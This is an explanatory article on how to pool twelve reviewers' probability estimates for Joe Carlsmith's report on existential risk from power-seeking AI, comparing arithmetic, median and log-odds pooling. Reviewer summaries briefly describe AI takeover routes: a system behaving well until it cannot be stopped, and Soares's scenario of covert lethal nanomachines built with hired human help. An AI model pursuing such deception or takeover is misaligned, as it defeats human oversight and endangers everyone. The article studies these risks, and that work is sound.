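# Pooling the reviewers' estimates on Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

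## The report, its six premises and three ways to pool answers

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future to artificial intelligence. He split the question into six steps, gave each a probability, multiplied them and got about 5% by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft and give their own probabilities for the same steps. Twelve let Carlsmith publish their reviews and numbers, and their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

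Anyone who wants to use those reviews in a decision will probably want a single number, which requires a rule for combining the answers. The result depends heavily on the rule. The plain average of the twelve figures is about 17%, the median (the midpoint of the two middle answers) is about 2.8%, and the average on the log-odds scale, explained below, is about 1.3%.

### What Carlsmith asked

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the later version of the draft, deals with one route to disaster, in which AI systems with unintended goals seek power. He uses "power" loosely to mean whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals, such as money, computing resources and freedom from interference. An AI system with goals its designers did not intend could therefore have a reason to acquire power almost regardless of what those goals are. Carlsmith concentrates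 on this case because a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and will not resist when people try to stop it. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong humans too much power or goes wrong without seeking power.

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties, abbreviated as APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion. This is a lower bar than human-level ability at every task. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A strategically aware system has a model that can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and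 the environment. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a planner on this definition but has no strategic awareness, since it models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions. For Carlsmith, it is enough that treating a system as a planner predicts its behaviour well, whether or not it "really" has goals in any deep sense.

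Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction would normally qualify, but so could a future in which people survive with no say over anything important. He considers only *unintentional* disempowerment. He allows that humanity might one day rightly choose to share power with AI systems, and the definition would exclude that choice.

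### The six premises and the 5%

The argument is a chain. Each probability in it rests on the assumption that all the earlier premises hold.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
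| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
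| 6. Catastrophe | The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the estimates is valid even if the premises aren't independent. For any six statements, the probability that all of them hold equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. But for each estimate, the person answering must imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, for instance, is his estimate for a world where people have already built and deployed APS systems, and those systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage.

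He supports some of his estimates in more depth than others. For timelines, he drew on Open Philanthropy's investigations and the forecasting platform Metaculus. A model by his Open Philanthropy colleague Ajeya Cotra put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 above 65%, and the median Metaculus date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence was then 2038. He thought a probability below 10% would be "weirdly confident". The forecasts he used dated from spring 2021, and he encouraged readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. For incentives, his estimate was 80%, because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful in many tasks or to emerge as by-products of training. Most of the remaining 20% reflected the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do those tasks instead.

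Carlsmith found alignment difficulty much harder to judge because the premise compares safe systems with dangerous ones. A perfectly safe system may be very difficult to build, but the premise also requires that dangerous ones look good enough to deploy. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless a system was successfully hiding them, and he expected regulation, liability and fear of backlash to make doubtful systems less tempting to deploy. But he also considered factors that make deployment more likely, including competition, large profits and the likelihood that some developers would be less careful than others.

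Once those conditions are in place, Carlsmith thought high-impact failures more likely than not, though he expected many smaller incidents to come first and provoke some response. The trillion-dollar threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Going from there to disempowering everyone is a very large step, and he gave weight to the ways societies correct themselves, through product recalls, new laws, treaties or outright bans. He pointed out that some countries retreated from nuclear power after accidents. A very rapid rise in AI capabilities would leave less time for such corrections. He said he had not thought very much about the last premise.

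Carlsmith warned that the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a developer might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added "a percentage point or two" for such cases. He also worried that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise biases the answer downward. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and assigned them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is reassuringly close to his six-premise result, but by then he had spent a long time thinking in terms of the six, and he did not claim that the exercise removed the bias. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was focusing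 on.

Other people can assign their own probabilities to the six premises, and some did so unprompted. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah reported estimating his own before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3% overall, then moved to about 4% because he thought his probability for the fourth premise was too low. He considered the gap between his figure and Carlsmith's tiny compared with the uncertainty in both.

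### Later figures from Carlsmith

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the probabilities of the six premises at their 2021 values, so readers can't tell from them which premises he had come to think more likely.

In November 2025, Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" on the technology that such companies are building destroying the entire future of the human species. This is compatible with the 2022 revision, but it answers a broader question, with no 2070 deadline, no chain of premises and no restriction to power-seeking. According to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research organisation Forethought, he now works on the constitution for Anthropic's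 Claude models, and Open Philanthropy has become Coefficient Giving. Of his published figures, only the original 5% comes with probabilities for the six premises, so it is the only one that readers can compare with the reviewers' answers step by step.

### How the reviews came about

Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews, and Carlsmith posted them on 16 December 2021, with replies to some of the comments, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He added a review by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023, bringing the total to twelve. Ten reviewers are named, and the other two are identified only as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. All completed the same survey, and Carlsmith gathered their probabilities and main objections in one table.

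An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format, so outsiders can't include any answer it may contain. With only twelve public answers, a thirteenth could shift some of the pooled figures noticeably.

In October 2023 Carlsmith added results from a separate panel of 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. The forecasting company Good Judgment had recruited them to review the report and answer a very similar survey, under a contract for which Open Philanthropy recommended $231,000. The pooled figures for the twelve reviewers exclude the superforecasters' estimates.

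The twelve reviewers are not a random sample. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, the reviewers chose whether to be public, and the postings span nineteen months in which opinion about AI was changing. Any pooled figure describes the views of these twelve people. Whether it is also informative about the risk depends on how good their judgement is and how the pooling treats their disagreements.

### Three pools

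Suppose that n people give probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the same event. The *arithmetic pool* is the plain average:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The *median pool* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. With an even number of answers, such as twelve, it is the midpoint of the two middle ones.

The third rule needs a change of scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and a probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, or about 0.001. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: −2.20 for 10%, −6.91 for 0.1%, and exactly 0 for 50%. The *geometric-odds pool* is the average of the log odds, turned back into a probability:

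L = (1/n) × [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))]

pool = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The name comes from the fact that averaging logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds themselves.

If one person says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is 5.05%. Their log odds average −4.55, or odds of about 1 to 95, which is a probability of about 1.04%. The results differ by a factor of nearly five because the two rules measure distance differently. In plain probabilities, the drop from 10% to 1% is nine percentage points and the drop from 1% to 0.1% is less than one. In log odds, the two drops are almost the same size, so averaging log odds treats the choice of 0.1% over 1% as a substantial disagreement.

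Pooling odds also has a practical advantage over the simpler method of taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. The simpler method would give the two people a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 94.8% chance of no catastrophe, which do not add up to 100%. With odds, the two results always do. However, the log odds of zero are minus infinity, so a single answer of exactly zero would make the pooled result zero unless someone else had answered 100%.

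With two answers the median is the same as the average, so separating all three rules takes a third person. Let that person say 3%, and then change one of the outer answers at a time:

| Answers | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, 3%, 10% | 4.4% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 0.001%, 3%, 10% | 4.3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1%, 3%, 70% | 24.4% | 3% | 4.0% |

Making the lowest answer a hundred times smaller barely changes the average, but it cuts the geometric-odds pool by almost four-fifths. Raising the highest answer from 10% to 70% multiplies the average by more than five and the geometric-odds pool by less than three. The median doesn't change in either case, which helps if the extreme answers are mistakes but loses any information they carry. Carlsmith's reviewers include people at both extremes, so these effects also matter when pooling their estimates.

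A single number may also not be the right way to summarize the risk. Alex Bates, in the contest essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI but preferred to present a whole distribution. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when the conditional probabilities in a chain are uncertain across several orders of magnitude. The highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers is almost four million times the lowest, so it is unclear which single figure, if any, can represent the panel.

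## The twelve reviewers' answers and the three pooled results

Every reviewer received the same questionnaire, which summarised Carlsmith's argument stage by stage and asked for a probability at each step. In the instructions at the top of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Open Philanthropy said it wanted only "a loose sense" of what each reviewer thought and suggested treating the numbers as preferences between bets. On that reading, someone who calls an event less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 on one face of a ten-sided die than win it if the event happens. This works well enough for probabilities around 10% or 50% but is much harder to use for 0.001%, and two of the twelve final answers are that low or lower.

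For the last numerical question, reviewers estimated the overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises hold. Strictly, this is the product of the six earlier answers. Some reviewers multiplied those answers, while others gave a separate judgement.

Here are the answers from Carlsmith's summary table, sorted from highest final answer to lowest. An asterisk marks a cell that needs explaining.

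| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Final answer | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 85% | –* | 95%* | 95% for 4–6 together* | –* | –* | >77%* | Shorter timelines; society will respond incompetently |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65%* | AI probably comes soon, and smaller disasters may not give enough warning |
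| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30%* | The framing underrates the problem of many developers |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Too little on the balance between safe and unsafe AI |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | Treats decisions to deploy AI as too rational |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | High-impact failures are somewhat easier to avoid |
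| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | blank* | 2% | Longer timelines; building such AI may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Early warnings and feedback should prevent big failures |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | Longer timelines; rogue AI is easier to stop |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Longer timelines; training AI not to seek power may be easy |
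| Anonymous 2 | >99%* | 50% | blank* | >80%* | far below 1%* | far below 0.1%* | <0.001%* | Ignores links with human misuse of AI |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | Too little argument that AI would seek power |

Part of this spread is deliberate. According to a reply under Carlsmith's post, Open Philanthropy approached a few people because it expected them to have well-developed views more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report's. It asked others because it wanted to see how thoughtful readers from different backgrounds would react, and it told the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, that its staff were welcome to contribute. It did not prioritise finding out what machine-learning researchers thought.

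### The irregular answers

Nate Soares then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses three premises instead of six, following a version Carlsmith had written as a check on his own estimate. Soares put 85% on APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 and, conditional only on that, 95% on alignment difficulty. He also put 95% on the remaining step, in which people deploy systems that seek power in unintended ways and those systems disempower humanity badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The three estimates multiply to 76.7%. Soares thought the numbers "a bit too low", partly because he expected some catastrophes to fall outside the three premises, and Carlsmith's table lists his answer as more than 77%.

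The philosopher David Wallace gave no figure for the last premise. His estimates for the first five multiply to 1.7%, and a sixth could only reduce that, so his final answer of 2% looks rounded.

Anonymous 2, the academic computer scientist, gave mostly bounds and left alignment difficulty blank. According to notes in the table, the timelines answer might be "more than 0.99%" instead of "more than 99%", and the reviewer may have misread the catastrophe premise. That premise is about how bad permanent disempowerment would be *if it happened*. The reviewer's answer, far below 0.1%, means that permanently losing all power, against humanity's intentions, would almost certainly not be a catastrophe, which would be a surprising belief. If the reviewer had given Carlsmith's 95% there, the other answers would imply only that the product is below about 0.5%.

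In all three pools, floors and bounds count as point estimates, so Soares counts as 77% and Anonymous 2 as 0.001%. Lifland counts as 30%, his figure for the six-premise route, although he also gave 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

### Calculating the pools

The next table repeats the final answers, with each reviewer's own product beside them and the log odds on the right.

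| Reviewer | Product of own premises | Final answer as coded | Log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 76.7% (three premises) | 77% | +1.21 |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 65% | +0.62 |
| Lifland | 30.0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% | −1.99 |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% | −2.31 |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% | −3.32 |
| Wallace | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% | −3.89 |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 2% | −3.89 |
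| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% | −5.29 |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.4% | −5.52 |
| Anonymous 2 | below 0.0005% | 0.001% | −11.51 |
| Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00002% | −15.42 |
| **Sum** | | **201.4%** | **−52.2** |
| **Sum divided by 12** | | **16.8%** | **−4.35** |

The arithmetic pool is 16.8%. The median pool is 2.75%, the midpoint of the sixth and seventh answers, 2% and 3.5%. The geometric-odds pool is 1.3%, which corresponds to average log odds of −4.35, or odds of about 1 to 77.

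Seven of the twelve reviewers gave a lower answer than Carlsmith's 5%, yet the arithmetic pool is more than three times his figure. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland together supply 172 of the 201.4 percentage points in the total. If the other nine had all said zero, the average would still be 14.3%. The geometric-odds pool is about a quarter of Carlsmith's figure and depends just as heavily on the lowest answers. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 contribute −26.9 to the sum of the log odds, more than half of it. The median pool is a little over half of Carlsmith's figure and depends directly only on the answers in the middle, from Wallace, Anonymous 1 and the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

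Treating the bounds as exact estimates makes a modest difference. If "more than 77%" meant 90%, the arithmetic pool would rise to 17.9% and the geometric-odds pool to 1.4%. If "below 0.001%" meant 0.0001%, the arithmetic pool would barely change, but the geometric-odds pool would fall to 1.1%. The median would stay the same in both cases.

Nearly all the reviewers' final answers match the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, allowing for rounding. The clear exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to about 44% but whose final answer is 65%, because he thinks that multiplying through many stages understates the risk. Using his product instead would lower the arithmetic pool to 15.0% and the geometric-odds pool to 1.2%.

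A match doesn't always mean that the reviewer reached the same figure independently. Ben Garfinkel answered the last question in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* by reporting what his premises implied. He later commented under Carlsmith's post that he was a little surprised by how small the number was and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

### Adding Carlsmith to the panel

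Carlsmith also answered the questions, so one could count him as a thirteenth respondent.

| Respondents | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve reviewers | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| With Carlsmith at 5% | 15.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| With Carlsmith at 10% | 16.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The last row uses Carlsmith's 2022 revision to "more than 10%", again taken at face value. The median changes most in relative terms because adding any thirteenth answer above 3.5% makes Tarsney's answer the middle one.

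Carlsmith's numbers already influence the reviewers' answers, which is also a reason to leave him out. The reviewers had read his report, and his probabilities appeared in the questionnaire. Aschenbrenner explicitly adopted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Of the eleven reviewers who gave a separate probability for incentives, four chose exactly his 80%. Some of them may have arrived at it on their own, but the twelve sets of answers are not independent.

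### How modest differences multiply

Lifland and Aschenbrenner differ by no more than a factor of four on any premise, although their final answers, 30% and 0.5%, look as if they came from quite different views of the world.

| Premise | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Ratios multiplied so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 2.9 |
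| 3. Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.875 | 5.5 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 1.38 | 7.6 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 80% | 20% | 4 | 30 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 58 |

Lifland is higher on every premise, so none of the differences cancel. Six factors of just under two are enough to produce a 58-fold gap. (The rounded final answers, 30% and 0.5%, differ by a factor of 60.)

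The same thing happens when one person varies his own assumptions. Besides his central estimate, Carlsmith worked out a high-end version of about 40% and a low-end version of about 0.1%. Eight of the twelve reviewers' final answers lie between those two figures.

Lifland's and Aschenbrenner's estimates differ by the largest ratio on disempowerment. Aschenbrenner expected dangerous systems to appear in a world already full of other capable AI, where competing systems and ordinary human institutions would keep them in check. He compared a power-seeking AI to a hostile state, which rivals can contain even when it is very strong. He also thought computing power would be easy to cut off, since a navy can stop shipments of chips and missiles can destroy data centres. An AI could get around these defences by behaving well for years while people gave it more and more control, but he found it implausible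 that many different systems, including those of rival armies, would all deceive people in this way.

Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems does not guarantee that humans stay competitive with them. Chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans as a whole, even though no single human rules the world and humans constantly check one another. He also doubted that people could safely set one untrustworthy system to fight another, since helping it win would mean giving it more resources and autonomy. These replies weaken the comparison with hostile states, because humans run those states. They don't establish how long people could use the other available tools to hold off systems more capable than humans, which Carlsmith identified as the main source of the disagreement.

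Aschenbrenner's 50% for catastrophe comes partly from the same reasoning. If people would successfully resist any system with obviously terrible goals, the systems that gain control will mostly have goals that are only slightly wrong. He imagined an AI that maximises economic output and neglects opera, and thought the result might be no worse than present-day society. Carlsmith expected most takeovers to happen because people were unable to stop them, so he saw no reason to think that those systems' goals would be nearly right.

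Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to come later than very capable AI in general, because long-range strategic planning seemed much harder. He calculated that his answer would be about 1.3% instead of 0.5% with Carlsmith's timelines.

### Where the reviewers differ most

The table below gives the lowest and highest answer to each premise. The last two columns omit Thorstad and Anonymous 2, whose final answers are close to zero.

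| Premise | Range, all reviewers | Ratio | Range without those two | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Timelines | 10% to 99% | 9.9 | 10% to 90% | 9 |
| 2. Incentives | 20% to 90% | 4.5 | 50% to 90% | 1.8 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 800 | 15% to 80% | 5.3 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 10% to 95% | 9.5 | 10% to 95% | 9.5 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5% or less to 95% | at least 190 | 20% to 95% | 4.8 |
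| 6. Catastrophe | below 0.1% to 98% | more than 980 | 50% to 98% | 2.0 |

Soares appears only under timelines because his other answers have different conditions or cover several premises at once. Among the ten reviewers in the right-hand columns, the highest estimate for each premise is less than ten times the lowest, but their final answers range from 0.4% to 77%, a ratio of about 190.

In each of two rows, one low answer accounts for much of the range. Wallace gives 10% for timelines, and the next lowest figure is Aschenbrenner's 25%. Anonymous 1 gives 10% for high-impact failures, and the next lowest, with Thorstad excluded, is Tarsney's 40%. Wallace and Anonymous 1 have the same final answer, 2%, but reach it differently. Wallace doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but thinks that, if they are built and alignment is hard, major failures are almost certain. Anonymous 1 thinks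 APS systems are very likely and hard to align but expects early warnings to prevent the failures. Evidence that powerful AI was arriving soon should therefore raise Wallace's final estimate much more than Anonymous 1's, a difference that is lost under any rule that pools only the final answers.

Garfinkel called alignment difficulty his most important disagreement with the report. He accepted that most conceivable goals would favour seizing power, but argued that AI developers do not pick goals at random. He expected them to penalise violent and coercive behaviour consistently during training. He also thought that behaving like a useful assistant was very far from conquering the world, and he couldn't see why training would take a system from one to the other without anyone noticing. He pointed out that some failures are unnatural for a product. Someone could easily make exploding trousers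 by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. He thought it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like those trousers or more like a plane that crashes.

Carlsmith liked the example, but his main worry was a different kind of training failure. A system might already want power and realise that it would do better to behave well until nobody could stop it. Training would then reward the good behaviour and reinforce the scheming behind it. Garfinkel was more open to this possibility for systems that plan, since overseers might not be able to see what a system was considering, but he said he felt "fairly confused" about how much difference planning makes.

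His 15% for alignment difficulty is 2.7 times lower than Carlsmith's 40%. His 30% for timelines is 2.2 times lower than Carlsmith's 65%, so it lowers his final answer almost as much, although far less of his review is about timelines.

Soares's estimates have to be compared with Carlsmith's on the three-premise version, to which Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's probabilities are higher by factors of 1.3, 2.7 and 4.75, which multiply to about 17. The largest factor is for the last step, from systems that are hard to align to a catastrophe. Soares expected sufficiently deep reasoning to let an AI system gain an overwhelming advantage, for example by designing microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He thought the main obstacle to building such machines was intellectual, and that an AI with an internet connection could hire people to do the physical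 work. Carlsmith found such stories harder to tell without nanotechnology, engineered organisms or unlimited hacking ability. Soares gave a 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2070, mostly because APS systems might take longer to arrive than he expected.

These comparisons depend on where each reviewer drew the line between one premise and the next. Aschenbrenner said that under disempowerment he had mostly counted takeovers that would be catastrophic. If he had included milder ones, he would have given the catastrophe premise a lower probability. The factors of 4 and 1.9 between him and Lifland therefore partly reflect where they drew that line, and the combined factor of 7.6 is more reliable. Garfinkel also had trouble separating high-impact failures from disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows growth, and he would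 rather have skipped the premise about high-impact failures and estimated the chance of disempowerment directly.

### Two answers behind Thorstad's 0.00002%

Multiplying the philosopher David Thorstad's answers on the six premises gives a probability about 233,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. But he is more pessimistic than Carlsmith on two of the premises, with 75% against 65% for timelines and 98% against 95% for catastrophe. His lower answers for incentives and high-impact failures reduce the product by factors of 4 and 2.2.

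Most of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two premises. Carlsmith put both at 40%, while Thorstad put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, which are lower by factors of 400 and 80. Together these two premises account for a factor of 32,000, and the other four account for a factor of only about 7.

With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and Thorstad's own for the other four, the answer would be 0.7%, higher than Aschenbrenner's or Garfinkel's. Putting 0.7% into the panel would leave the median at 2.75% and the arithmetic pool at 16.8%, but it would raise the geometric-odds pool from 1.3% to 3.0%.

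## The case for averaging the probabilities

People who favour averaging the probabilities usually have in mind someone who has several conflicting estimates and doesn't know which to trust. Alex Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, imagined two experts who put the chance of the same event at 1% and 10%. For someone with no other knowledge of the subject, he preferred the plain average, 5.5%, to the 3.2% that comes from averaging log odds.

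### If one reviewer is right

Suppose that one of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers has a roughly correct model of the risk, that the other eleven have nothing useful to add, and that nobody can tell which reviewer is the right one. Each then has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, and

P(catastrophe) = (1/12) × p₁ + (1/12) × p₂ + … + (1/12) × p₁₂

The result is the arithmetic pool, 16.8%. It follows from the assumptions by the ordinary rules of probability.

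A commenter on Bates's essay gave a version with coins. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but the player doesn't know which. The player wins only if both land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the player will win 25% of such games in the long run. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking, because it makes an average profit of $5. Averaging the log odds of 1% and 49% gives about 9%, and at 9% the same bet appears to lose about $11 on average.

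Mennen added the condition that the experts must still seem equally credible after they have given their answers. Someone who sees Thorstad's 0.00002% and decides that he is less likely than the others to be right should still average the probabilities, but give his less weight.

The weights should also change as evidence comes in. AlexMennen argued in comments that if two experts start with equal weight, and one thought the evidence twice as likely as the other did, that expert is now twice as likely to have the correct model and should get twice the weight. Soares gave Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems will become feasible, 85%, and Wallace gave it 10%. If it came true, Soares would therefore have 8.5 times Wallace's weight. All the reviewers would also raise their own estimates of catastrophe, since one of its conditions would have been met. The pooled estimate would rise to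 26.8%, compared with 23.6% if the weights stayed equal. Defenders of averaging log odds prefer fixed weights because pooling and updating then give the same result in either order, a property called external Bayesianity.

### Expected losses

Decision-makers also need the average to calculate an expected loss. A safety programme that cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the size of the risk, would lower the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points if Soares is right and by 0.04 if Garfinkel is right. The average benefit across all twelve reviewers is 1.7 points, exactly a tenth of the arithmetic pool. Someone using the geometric-odds pool would put the benefit at 0.13 points and might reject a programme that was well worth its cost.

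Toby Ord made a similar objection in comments on a post in which the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended averaging log odds. Ord compared a guaranteed gain of 10 with a gamble that pays 500 with some unknown probability and otherwise nothing. Two experts put that probability at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging their probabilities gives 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so it beats the guaranteed gain. Averaging their log odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5, so it is worse.

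Ord then lowered the second expert's answer to 0.0000001%. The average of the probabilities barely changes, and the gamble is still worth 25. But the log-odds average falls to about 0.001%, and the gamble would look worse than the certain 10 even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord thought this "seems crazy" when one of the two experts gives a 10% chance of winning. If the second expert said exactly zero, no prize would be large enough to justify the gamble under log-odds averaging.

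He didn't think averaging probabilities was always right, though. In another of his examples, two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, and the decision-maker cares about how long the institution will last. Those estimates imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05% a year and a lifespan of only about 20 years. Averaging the log odds gives about 100 years, which is closer to 505 but still far too low. The safe procedure is to calculate the expected value under each expert's view and then average those values. This gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities only when the value at stake is proportional to the probability.

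Averaging the probabilities usually suits Carlsmith's question, because the reviewers estimated the chance of a single event by a fixed date, and the expected loss from that event is its probability times the size of the loss. To estimate how long civilisation is likely to survive, a decision-maker would first have to convert each reviewer's answer into a yearly risk, and the arithmetic average would then be the wrong input.

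One commenter under Mennen's post suggested averaging probabilities for bets and log odds for forecasts that will be scored for accuracy. Someone replied that forecasters do best under a properly designed score by stating the same probability they would bet at. If so, the two purposes don't seem to call for different pooling methods.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Mennen's first argument against averaging log odds uses an example that doesn't involve decisions. Three experts each favour a different outcome among A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen.

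| | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Average of probabilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Average of log odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |

The odds for A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. B and C also get 32.5%, so the three results add up to less than 100%, even though one of the three outcomes must happen. Pooling the experts' answers for "A or B" directly gives 67.5%, but adding the pooled figures for A and B gives only 65%.

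The discrepancy here is small, but it can be much larger when probabilities are low. Suppose two reviewers agree that the risk of catastrophe by 2070 is 10%. One assigns 9% to the period before 2045 and 1% to the period after, and the other does the reverse. Averaging log odds gives each period about 3%, or about 6% in total. Averaging the probabilities gives each period 5%, which adds up to the 10% they agree on.

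A commenter called the three-outcome example "somewhat contrived", since the pooled chances of yes and no do add up to 100% for a single yes-or-no question. Carlsmith's final question is of this kind, so the example doesn't show that 1.3% is incoherent. It becomes relevant if someone divides the risk by date or type of catastrophe.

Others replied that the results can be renormalized, meaning scaled up to sum to 100%. In the example this gives each outcome one third, as it should. Mennen answered that the pooled probability of A would then depend on which other questions the experts had been asked. It would be 32.5% if they were asked only about A, and 33.3% if they were also asked about B and C. He added that scaling can only raise the figure for A. Someone who knows in advance that hearing more answers will raise a probability, whatever those answers are, should have raised it already.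 The plain average avoids the problem because it preserves every sum that all the experts agree on.

This seems a good reason to distrust averaged log odds as a general account of what a group believes, but a weaker reason to expect bad forecasts from them. Mennen called the method "senseless" in his post, but in later comments he no longer stood by the word because the method had apparently done well on questions with known outcomes. He still suspected that it gave too much weight to extreme outliers.

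### Dependence on the highest answers

With twelve respondents, one person can move the average of the probabilities by at most 8.3 percentage points, by switching from 0% to 100%. Mennen counted this limit as protection against unreliable sources, since a single sufficiently extreme answer can move an average of log odds by any amount. On Carlsmith's panel, the limit protects far better against mistaken low answers than against mistaken high ones.

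| Change to the panel | Arithmetic pool |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.8% |
| Leave out Soares | 11.3% |
| Leave out Soares and Kokotajlo | 5.9% |
| Leave out Thorstad | 18.3% |
| Leave out Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 20.1% |
| Raise Thorstad's answer to 0.1% | 16.8% |

Leaving out Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates lowers the average by almost two-thirds, while multiplying Thorstad's by 5,000 raises it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

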